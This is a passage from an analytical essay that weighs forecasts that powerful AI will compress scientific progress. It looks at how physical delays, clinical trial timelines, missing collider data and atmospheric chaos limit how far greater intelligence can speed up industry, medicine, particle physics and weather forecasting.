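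Other delays come from the process itself. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of sequential steps and typically spends around three months in the factory. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. An AI might invent a process with fewer steps or a faster-setting concrete, but the old waiting times apply until someone has tested the new method and built with it. Permission to build a power station or connect to the grid requires the agreement of officials and neighbours, so even if an AI prepared the application in an hour, the decision could still take a year.

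### How fast automated industry could double

Binder's estimate of how fast automated industry could double its output accounts for construction delays. These matter more in a fast-growing economy because equipment tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more equipment. If the economy grows at a rate g, capital that waits L years before it becomes useful costs e^(gL) times as much once lost growth is counted. A six-month wait adds about 1.5 percent to the cost when growth is 3 percent a year, and about 49 percent when g is 0.8, a rate at which output doubles in ten months.

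Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average wait corresponds to a building that takes about a year. He also assumes that mining needs twice as much capital as it does now. Under these assumptions, output doubles in 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they run nonstop. In one illustration that allows for consumption, the doubling times lengthen to 2.2 and 1.2 years. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives each industry its own delay, which barely changes the result.

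The main objection, raised by readers of Binder's first article, is that producing the most advanced chips is so complex, and takes so long to expand, that extra spending might not speed up the expansion enough. One reader singled out extreme ultraviolet lithography. Binder replied that semiconductors make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector of his data.

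That concession matters because his data measure purchases in dollars, and an input can be cheap but essential. If robots cannot work without advanced chips, a shortage of lithography machines could stop robot production even if those machines are a small share of the economy. Binder's reply is stronger for the long run, when the chip industry has had time to grow, than for the first few doublings. His one-year figure is for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Starting from today's economy, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

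### Limits and delays

One reader of Amodei's essay thought that energy production could rise more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpassed the best human experts in 2027 and people went as fast as possible. Physical law would allow this. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now uses, and that collecting all the sun's output would multiply that by another billion. But a ten-billion-fold increase takes about 33 doublings, or one every three months for eight years. At Binder's fastest rate, one doubling every nine months, energy production would grow about 1,600-fold in that time.

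Physical law limits how much computing anyone can get from a joule of energy, however intelligent they are. Today's chips are so far from that limit that it has almost no effect on how much computing AI companies can add next year. The wait for gas turbines does affect next year's growth, although it will end once manufacturers have built enough factories. For chips and power, such delays matter far more than physical law within Amodei's five to ten years. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, a gas turbine ordered immediately with a six-year lead time would arrive in 2033, more than halfway through a ten-year window.

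## Drug development: how far trials limit faster discovery

More factories will shorten the wait for gas turbines, but a trial that follows patients for five years to learn whether a drug prevents strokes will take at least five years, however many hospitals join it. Amodei's boldest forecast is that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

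### Why Amodei expects a compressed century

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or changing them precisely, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He thinks hundreds more could be made and that most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He expects that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, the rest of biology and medicine would speed up too.

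The forecast therefore depends on whether skill limits the rate of discovery. Amodei infers that it does because the same people make these discoveries repeatedly, they could often have made them years earlier, and the successful projects were often cheap.

Repeated success rules out pure luck. If 50 discoveries fell at random among 10,000 equally placed laboratories, the chance that any laboratory made two would be only about 12 percent. But a first success also attracts money and staff, so a better test would compare the later output of scientists who made a big discovery with that of rivals who narrowly missed it.

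Amodei dates the CRISPR delay from the 1980s, which makes it look longer than it was. In 1987 biologists had found only an unexplained pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. They did not recognize it as part of an immune system until the mid-2000s, after comparing it with virus sequences that had since become available, and they turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Much of the 25 years was spent waiting for data. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, who had the idea early but struggled for years to win support. An AI with a good idea would also need someone to pay for the experiments.

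Successes from small, cheap projects are the weakest of the three signs, because people remember the project that worked and forget the others. If one such project in 200 succeeds, each discovery takes 200 projects on average. The same selection affects Amodei's whole list, which leaves out equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. The list also includes genome sequencing, which owes much to a 15-year government programme. A fair test would collect ideas that looked promising in some past year, before anyone knew which would work, and check whether the ablest scientists' ideas succeeded more often.

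High returns to intelligence in biology still seem plausible, but nothing in these signs yields a factor of ten.

### Slow experiments and poor measurements

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty replied to Amodei that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational, and that slow experiments are probably the greatest. Almost every project in molecular biology requires cloning, which means copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, and this takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. If each experiment must wait for the previous one and begins with a week of cloning, at most 52 can be done in a year, so a sequence of 500 would take more than nine years, whoever designs them.

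McCarty also thinks biologists measure cells too poorly for an AI to simulate them. Biologists can't predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene, so they have to try it. When scientists deleted the gene Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the mice died soon after birth, while the rest appeared normal. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organization FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the leak, a robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

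Amodei can partly answer this, because the powerful AI he describes would design experiments and invent instruments as well as analyse data. Such an AI could work on some of McCarty's own suggestions, such as replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or finding ways to copy genes without living cells. Amodei and McCarty disagree mostly about what should come first. McCarty wants to start with better experiments, because he doubts that a superintelligence could do its best work in biology with today's data.

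### How long each stage takes

A drug that looks promising in the laboratory and in animals goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety and dosage, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve the drug.

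Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated how long each stage takes and how many drugs survive it, using data from 2000 to 2018. The last column of the table has success rates for 2014 to 2023 from the data company Citeline, published in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Length (months) | Months until the next stage starts | Patients per trial | Success rate, 2000–2018 data | Success rate, 2014–2023 |
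|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | 31.2 | 31.2 | – | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 27.8 | 16.6 | 51 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 34.0 | 27.2 | 235 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 38.0 | 25.9 | 630 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 | – | 88% | 92% |

Companies often start one phase before finishing the last, so the whole process takes 9.8 years, including 7.2 after Phase I begins. The older success rates imply that about 12.5 percent of drugs entering Phase I reach the market, while the newer ones imply 6.7 percent.

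Other estimates of the time in trials are longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years from Phase I to approval for 2011 to 2020. Average clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). AI had not shortened the average time in trials by then, whatever its effect on drug discovery.

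Amodei wrote in June 2026 that regulators typically spend seven to eight years on a drug candidate, a figure that must include the trials they require. The review itself takes about 16 months. Sertkaya and Berger (2024) note in *Drug Development* that this includes the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions.

### Which parts of a trial intelligence can shorten

Recruiting patients took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. AI can search medical records for suitable patients, choose hospitals that recruit well and drop needless entry conditions, but it cannot increase the number of people with a rare disease, and patients still have to agree to take part. In Applied Clinical Trials, Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at IQVIA, which sells trial services, writes that he thinks scientific ability is no longer the main obstacle to productivity, and that how companies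 run their trials and overworked hospital staff matter more. He has a commercial reason to say this, but the increase in recruitment time fits his view.

Follow-up, the time researchers spend watching each patient, depends mostly on the disease. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 90,366 trials and found that Phase III trials last an average of 58.6 months for cancer drugs and 14.8 months for vaccines. Many cancer trials cannot finish until enough patients have died or got worse. Greater intelligence could help researchers shorten follow-up by finding a surrogate outcome, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage that predicts the later result, but they would still have to show that the prediction is reliable.

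Follow-up can be a small part of a trial's total length. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses figures from a trial of several drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The paper allows 37 months to test one drug in 160 people, but each patient is followed for only six months in the comparison. Most of the other 31 months could be shortened. Better design has already saved more than half the time by combining Phases II and III, which typically take 6.7 years when companies run them one after the other.

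Analysis is mostly reasoning, and powerful AI could do it within hours of receiving clean data. It could prepare an application for approval just as quickly, though regulators would still need time to judge it. Companies also lose time between trials while they make decisions and find money and staff. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. A better-managed company could eliminate much of this delay.

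### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that does not speed up limits the whole, can be written as a formula. When a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Suppose a drug needs four years of research followed by six years of trials, so that p is 0.4.

| Change | Research (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
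|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Research ten times as fast | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Research instant | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Trials halved | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Research ten times as fast and trials halved | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Once research is ten times as fast, another tenfold speedup saves about four months, while shortening the trials by a tenth saves seven months. Faster research also makes shorter trials more valuable, because halving their length speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.4 at today's pace of research and 1.9 when research is ten times as fast.

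The result depends on whether the estimate includes the basic research that precedes drug development. If a drug requires 25 years of basic biology and then ten years of development, and AI makes only the biology ten times as fast, the total falls from 35 years to 12.5. Amodei's forecast is mainly about the basic biology, which estimates of drug development time usually leave out.

### The first drug and the number of drugs

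Even if trials took as long as they do now, companies could run more at once. Drug companies launched 79 new medicines worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years. With ten times as many good candidates and enough patients, ten times as many drugs could reach the market each year, although the first would not arrive any sooner.

The next table shows what this would mean over ten years if research takes 0.4 years, existing projects supply drugs at the usual rate until the first AI-discovered drug arrives, and the rate then jumps tenfold. The last column gives the jump needed to produce a century's worth of drugs in those ten years.

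| Years in trials | First AI-discovered drug (year) | Years' worth of drugs after ten years | Increase needed for a century's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.4 | 42 | 26-fold |
| 3 | 3.4 | 69 | 15-fold |
| 1 | 1.4 | 87 | 11-fold |

In all of these cases, no AI-discovered drug arrives in the first year, however large the increase. Amodei is therefore right that a century of progress might fit into ten years but not into one. He gives the same reason, that experiments and hardware cause an unavoidable delay, though much of the work can proceed in parallel. But if trials take six years, the shorter end of his range, five years, is impossible for medicine, because no AI-discovered drug would arrive by then. He himself assumes that each drug takes about one year from start to finish, which is close to the bottom row.

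Parallel trials also need patients. Sertkaya and Berger report an average of 1.71 Phase I trials, 1.52 Phase II trials and 2.66 Phase III trials for each application. With the patient numbers and older success rates above, that means roughly 5,300 volunteers for every approved drug, including those who tested drugs that failed. Approving 79 drugs a year would take about 420,000 volunteers, and approving ten times as many would take about 4.2 million.

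With better candidates, fewer volunteers would test drugs that fail. If no candidate ever failed, each approved drug would need about 2,100 volunteers, so the same number of people would be enough for 2.5 times as many approved drugs. A tenfold increase would also require smaller trials or more volunteers.

Counting drugs also overlooks how each treatment can depend on earlier ones. If each generation of treatments builds on what doctors learned from giving the last one to patients, a century at ten years a round allows ten rounds, while a decade at 3.4 years a round allows fewer than three. Amodei assumes that a drug needs only "a few tries", and he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That pace could be possible across a thousand separate diseases, but it is much harder to believe for one disease that needs many rounds of trial and error in people.

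### Large effects and Covid vaccines

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. A trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of two groups to detect an average difference of d standard deviations between them, if researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 therefore needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs about 25.

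Smaller trials take less time to recruit, but a drug whose benefit takes two years to appear still needs two years of follow-up. Safety testing also requires a minimum number of people, however well the drug works. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Doctors may accept a smaller trial's uncertainty about rare side effects when the drug treats a deadly cancer, but probably not when it is a pill that healthy people take for decades.

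Promising drugs already get through clinical development faster. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that development is about three years shorter for drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogate outcomes, and about 1.3 years shorter for those the FDA designates as breakthroughs. Even with these large reductions, most such drugs still take far longer than Amodei's one year.

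His best example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which went from the first human trial to emergency authorization in the United States in nine months, though full approval took longer. Companies overlapped their trials, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the results. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases, but their trial still needed about 43,000 people because so few of them caught Covid, only about 170 by the main analysis. The trial was quick because the virus was spreading fast. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take longer because the disease develops slowly.

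Amodei thinks the vaccines should have taken about two months. For some infections, researchers could get closer to that by deliberately infecting volunteers, one of the faster designs that Cho and colleagues discuss. The nine months show how much recruitment, gaps and review can shrink when a government treats a medicine as urgent, but probably no government could treat 790 medicines a year that way.

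### Rules that changed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the FDA said it would normally ask for one pivotal trial (the kind on which approval mainly rests), along with supporting evidence. It had long asked for two, although Congress removed any legal requirement for a second in 1997, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. Companies often run both trials at the same time, so dropping one reduces the number of patients needed more than it shortens development. One fewer Phase III trial per drug would lower the figure of 5,300 volunteers by about a fifth.

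Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval* reports that the FDA may still want two trials when the first measures a short-term or surrogate outcome. A company that uses an early measurement to shorten follow-up could therefore have to run a second trial. A critic quoted in RAPS's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trial* said that a single trial can lead to a faster rejection.

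A draft FDA framework from February 2026 goes further for very rare diseases. The first study of a treatment in people may also serve as its pivotal trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The framework gives priority to gene-editing and RNA-based treatments. This is close to what Amodei hopes for, but it covers a narrow group of treatments, mainly for diseases with too few patients for an ordinary trial.

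The FDA has also tried to shorten its own part of the process. Hogan Lovells' *FDA breaks new ground for rare disease approval pathways* describes a pilot programme that gives selected companies a review in two months. The agency has missed some of its deadlines and took four months to reject one drug, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. Even a four-month review would be about a year shorter than the average.

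In September, Wu (2026) reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that another pilot, part of a plan called Operation Trialblazer, pairs drugmakers with research institutions to start human testing sooner. The plan will leave "self-inflicted" delays in place, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*. Together these changes could take a year or two off the path to approval for some drugs, but they do little to shorten follow-up.

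### Better models in place of trials

Amodei's most ambitious reply is that AI could develop cell and animal tests, or computer simulations, that predict what a drug will do in people. Companies could then drop bad candidates early and eventually skip some trials. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review of drug failures since 1963, also argues for new test methods.

The record of AI-designed drugs is more encouraging on safety than on whether they work. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies recently passed Phase I, a substantially higher rate than for comparable drugs. They did no better than the others in Phase II, and the sample was small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a similar pattern in an earlier group, where nearly 90 percent passed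 Phase I but only about 40 percent passed Phase II, which is in line with the historical average for that phase. It cites a sceptical explanation from Bender and others that most of these drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

Phase II has the lowest success rate, and so the most room for improvement. Raising the Phase I success rate from 60 to 75 percent, with nothing else changed, would produce a quarter more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. Doubling the Phase II rate would produce twice as many, but it requires knowing which biological process to change in a sick person, and AI has not yet proved better than human researchers at this. These drugs also entered trials before the models of 2026 existed, so their results are weak evidence of what current AI could do.

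Researchers could test a simulation against the results of past trials. The database that Cho and colleagues used covers more than 20,000 drugs. If a model correctly predicted the results of trials that were not in its training data, researchers would have some reason to trust it without waiting for new trials. They would have less reason to trust its predictions about a drug that works in an entirely new way, which is the kind of drug Amodei most wants.

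Ageing is the hardest case. No trial has shown that a drug greatly extends human life, so researchers have no result to check a simulation against. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, which would let researchers judge a drug in months. But proving that the measure predicts lifespan would take decades. He concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within his ten-year timeframe without anyone yet knowing it.

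## Particle physics: when better reasoning cannot replace missing data

Amodei chose particle physics to illustrate how missing data can hold back even superintelligent researchers. Researchers who study ageing can at least run many small experiments at once, but particle physicists get their highest-energy collisions from a single machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. The LHC collides protons inside several detectors, and two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, each run one.

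### What the collisions can decide

A measurement can rule out a theory only if the theory predicts a measurably different result. The best-tested theory is the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity. ATLAS combined 26 measurements of the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered in 2012, and found that the LHC produces it at a rate within 1 percent of the Standard Model's prediction, with an uncertainty of about 5 percent. A rival theory that changes the rate by 2 percent fits the data just as well, and theorists can invent any number of such theories.

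Physicists do not yet know how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself, a quantity called its self-coupling. Measuring it would help show how the Higgs field, which gives other particles mass, switched on as the early universe cooled. In the Standard Model, the change was smooth. An abrupt change, with bubbles forming as in boiling water, might help explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Several theories with an abrupt change predict a larger self-coupling than the Standard Model does.

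Physicists measure the self-coupling by counting collisions that produce two Higgs bosons. The LHC has more than enough energy to produce these pairs, but the Standard Model predicts only about one per 2.5 trillion collisions. Between 2015 and 2018, about 11 quadrillion collisions took place in each detector. These should have produced around 4,500 pairs per detector, nearly all of them hard to tell from more common events. The combined data from both detectors for those years are consistent with a self-coupling anywhere from −0.7 to 6.1 times the predicted value.

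The LHC is closed for a four-year upgrade, according to Digital Journal's *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade* (2026). The upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030, according to *Combination of searches for nonresonant Higgs boson pair production in proton-proton collisions* (2025). Over its lifetime it should give each team about 240 quadrillion collisions and more than 100,000 Higgs pairs. In *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (2025), the teams expect to measure the self-coupling to within 30 percent with these data. That would rule out nearly every version of an abrupt change in the four kinds of theory they considered, while two-thirds as much data would leave some versions possible. Even then, physicists would have to assume a general form for the theory, because the self-coupling alone does not determine how the Higgs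 field behaves.

### Collisions that nobody recorded

Bunches of protons cross inside each detector about 40 million times a second, far too often for the teams to store every result. A system called the trigger selects within moments which crossings to keep. Between 2015 and 2018, ATLAS kept about 1,250 a second, or one in 32,000. Physicists choose the selection criteria, so the trigger may discard something they did not expect, a fear the physicist Kyle Cranmer described to Nautilus.

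The trigger also discards many events that physicists want. About a third of Higgs pairs decay into four bottom quarks, which look much like ordinary debris. *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state* (2026) reports that the old CMS trigger kept only 18 percent of these events. The LHC should have produced roughly 1,400 of them inside CMS from 2016 to 2018, so the trigger discarded about 1,150.

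No later analysis can recover those events. Let θ be the fact about nature that physicists want to know, D the recorded data, and R any result they calculate from D. Information theory has a theorem, the data processing inequality, which states that

I(R; θ) ≤ I(D; θ)

where I measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A cleverer analyst can bring the left side closer to the right side but can never push it higher. If two theories predict exactly the same recorded data, no calculation from those data can separate them.

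Intelligence can still improve what the detector records next. For the run that began in 2022, CMS added a neural network to its trigger, the system that selects which collisions to record. The network rejects about five times as much background as the old method while keeping the same share of bottom quarks. The trigger kept 37 percent of the four-quark events in 2022 and 45 percent in 2023. An AI that designed a better trigger before 2030 could give physicists more useful data from the same collider, but it could not recover data from past collisions that were never recorded.

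### How much data a better analysis is worth

Suppose a search selects S real events and B background events that look the same. The background fluctuates by about √B, so the statistical significance of the signal is roughly

Z = S / √B

Doubling the number of collisions doubles both S and B, which raises Z by a factor of √2. Significance therefore grows with the square root of the data, so making an analysis 1.5 times as sensitive raises significance as much as collecting 1.5², or 2.25, times as many collisions. In projections for the upgraded LHC, 50 percent more data raises the expected significance by 20 percent, close to the 22 percent given by this rule.

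Machine learning has improved these searches a great deal. A bottom quark produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles, and usually travels a few millimetres before it decays. ATLAS now recognizes these jets with GN2, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) reports that GN2 rejects 3.5 times as many charm-quark jets, which most resemble bottom-quark jets, as its predecessor did.

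In *Improved analysis of non-resonant Higgs boson pair production* (2026), ATLAS searched for pairs in which one Higgs boson decays into bottom quarks and the other into tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. The expected significance was 65 percent higher than in the team's previous analysis. New data raised it by a factor of about 1.15, which leaves a factor of about 1.43 for everything else. A new machine-learning classifier added 15 to 20 percent, and better jet recognition added about 10 percent. The table uses the square-root rule to convert these and other gains into equivalent numbers of collisions.

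| Improvement | Gain in sensitivity | Worth this many times the data |
|---|---|---|
| CMS reanalyses its 2016–2018 four-quark data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ATLAS tau search, all gains except new data | 1.43 | 2.1 |
| ATLAS tau search, classifier and jet recognition only | 1.27–1.32 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Projections for the upgraded LHC, compared with the previous European strategy | 1.8–1.9 | 3.2–3.6 |

The last row compares forecasts for the same number of collisions. For the European physics strategy of 2020, ATLAS and CMS together expected to detect Higgs pairs with a significance of 4. They now expect 7.2, or 7.6 if some recent improvements carry over. With the older methods, the collider would have had to collect data for more than thirty years, instead of more than ten, to do as well. The teams single out deep learning for jet recognition as one reason, and the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) also credits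 better analysis methods and detector calibration. Neither the teams nor the book gives machine learning's share of the total improvement. In the ATLAS tau search, machine learning accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain that did not come from new data.

Amodei's example therefore understates what intelligence can do with existing measurements. Human physicists using specialized neural networks more than tripled the expected value of each collision in about five years, and powerful AI would probably find further improvements.

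These gains have a limit. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that when two theories make exact predictions, the best possible test compares how probable the observed data are under each. Neural networks approximate this test but cannot beat it. Nobody knows how close current searches are to that limit, but some returns are already falling. Although GN2 rejects charm jets 3.5 times as well, it improves the projected sensitivity of searches such as this one by at most 30 percent. Its successor, GN3, rejects them another 1.8 times as well, according to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026). But much of the remaining background contains real bottom quarks, which even a perfect jet classifier would accept.

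A more sensitive search also doesn't narrow the range of possible self-coupling values by the same proportion. The 65 percent gain in the ATLAS search's sensitivity shortened the expected range by only about 15 percent. Two ways of making Higgs pairs partly cancel each other, so the predicted number of pairs is lowest when the self-coupling is about 2.5 times the Standard Model value and rises on either side. A higher count than expected can therefore fit two different values. ATLAS saw such an excess, and its data allow a self-coupling of either −3.4 to 1.6 or 5.5 to 10.1 times the Standard Model value. Physicists can use the particles' energies and directions to distinguish the two ranges, but only with more events.

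If random fluctuations were the only source of error, reducing the uncertainty in the self-coupling from 27 percent to 3 percent would take 81 times as much data or an analysis nine times as sensitive. A muon collider could reach that precision more directly, but nobody yet knows how to build one. *Prospects for precision Higgs boson measurements at a 10 TeV muon collider* (2026) projects an uncertainty of roughly one to a few percent.

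### When more data would not help

The square-root rule fails when physicists don't know the size of the background well enough. If their estimate of B could be wrong by a fraction ε, the significance becomes roughly

Z = S / √(B + (εB)²)

As data accumulate, Z approaches the constant S/(εB). If the signal is 2 percent of the background and the background estimate is uncertain by 1 percent, Z cannot exceed 2, however long the collider runs. A better calculation that halves ε doubles this limit.

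Fluctuations still cause most of the uncertainty in the search for Higgs pairs. But for the Higgs boson's interactions with many other particles, the *Physics Briefing Book* projects that the largest uncertainty at the upgraded LHC will come from theorists' calculations of what the Standard Model predicts. The projections already assume that theorists will halve many of these uncertainties. Improving the calculations takes only reasoning and computing, like the mathematics in which AI advanced so quickly in 2026. Better reasoning could therefore reduce uncertainty that extra collisions would leave in place.

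### How much a superior mind could infer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a superior mind could learn from little evidence. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, a civilization full of Einsteins receives a picture from another universe every ten years and works out much of that universe's physics from the first few. He argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

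Yudkowsky's argument rests on how few bits it takes to specify a theory. One bit of evidence should be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. If the laws of physics could be written in 1,000 bits, 1,000 perfectly informative bits of evidence would be enough to pick them out from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely alternatives. Each picture in the story contains more than four million bits. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which assigns a probability to every theory a computer could run, favours those with short descriptions, and updates the probabilities with each observation. No real computer could carry this out, but he thinks human scientists fall so far short of it that their record is little guide to the limits of inference.

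A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that most of those bits have nothing to do with the question. Under Newton's theory, two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but so weakly that each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. A breeze pushes billions of times harder. The video shows only that apples accelerate downwards, which would also happen if the ground pulled on everything equally or if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment that shut out air currents.

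Bayes' rule shows what each side gets right. For two theories A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The first term on the right compares how plausible the theories were beforehand, and the second compares how well they predicted the data. Newton's theory and general relativity differ by roughly one part in a billion for a falling apple, so for webcam video the second term is almost exactly one and the video barely changes the odds between them. One reader of the reply argued that a superintelligence might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory and keep considering both. That supports Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, but it still would not know which theory was right.

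Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger on inventing theories than on choosing between them, and particle physicists already have plenty of theories. Their existing data may still contain a clue that a better theorist could use. The Standard Model contains about 25 numbers, such as particle masses, that physicists have to measure because the theory does not predict them. If a new theory with no adjustable parameters correctly predicted ten of them to three digits, the match would be very unlikely by chance, and physicists would have strong evidence for the theory without a new collider. Nobody knows whether such a theory exists. If it does, the returns to intelligence in particle physics could be much higher than Amodei expects.

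### Building the next collider

CERN has proposed a 91-kilometre ring, the Future Circular Collider, as the successor to the LHC. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion. CERN hopes for a decision around 2028 and collisions in the late 2040s. The first stage would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, and would test the Higgs self-coupling only indirectly. A second stage, from about the 2070s, would collide protons at around 85 teraelectronvolts (TeV), compared with a maximum of 14 TeV at the LHC, and would produce Higgs pairs in large numbers.

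Part of the wait is technical. Crews have to dig the tunnel, and engineers have to build and test thousands of components. The proton stage also needs stronger magnets to bend the beams. Each beam's energy in TeV is about 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the bending radius in kilometres. The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla, while the new ring would need about 14, and nobody has mass-produced accelerator magnets that strong. If an AI found a better superconductor, it could shorten the technical work or allow the collider to reach a higher energy in the same tunnel.

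But the technical work doesn't explain a twenty-year gap between approval and the first electron collisions. CERN broke ground on the LHC's 27-kilometre tunnel in 1983 and was colliding electrons and positrons there by 1989. The new tunnel is more than three times as long, though crews can dig several sections at once. Much of the extra time is due to funding. The new machine would cost roughly ten times CERN's annual budget, so CERN has to spread the spending over many years. It also has to finish paying for and running the upgraded LHC first, which it plans to operate until about 2041.

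CERN's member states also have to agree to pay. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the scientific case as settled, but not the funding. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, the physicist Florencia Canelli (2026) also thinks construction is far from guaranteed, and recalls that the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. By then its builders had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel in Texas. The collider was designed to reach 40 TeV, almost three times the LHC's maximum.

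## Weather forecasting: how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

Meteorologists receive millions of new measurements every day from satellites, balloons, aircraft and weather stations, whereas particle physicists have to build a collider to get better data. Detailed weather forecasts still stop being useful after a week or two because the atmosphere is chaotic. Weather is therefore a good test of the factor Amodei calls intrinsic complexity. He claims that even incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system "only marginally further ahead" than people and computers can today.

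### Why better measurements add so few days

If the starting error in a chaotic system is e₀ and it doubles every d days, the error after t days is

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/d)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which happens after

T = d · log₂(E/e₀)

days. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once its error has grown 32-fold. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Halving the starting error adds two days. Making it a thousand times smaller adds about twenty. Amodei makes the same point about computing power in a footnote, and adds that measurement error may reduce the gain further.

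Exponential error growth alone sets no final limit on forecasts, because a better measurement always adds some time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors also grow faster at smaller scales. A mistake about one thunderstorm spreads to the surrounding air within hours, and to whole weather systems over the following days. If so, each finer level of detail adds less time than the one before. For example, suppose that measuring everything larger than 1,000 kilometres gives a seven-day forecast, measuring down to 500 kilometres adds 3.5 days, and each further halving of the scale adds half as many days as the one before. The total approaches 14 days but never exceeds it, however fine the measurements.

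The usual estimate of two weeks is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's own model left out processes that drive and weaken real storms, and he later accepted this criticism. More realistic simulations have since put the limit at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics.

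### What AI forecasts have gained

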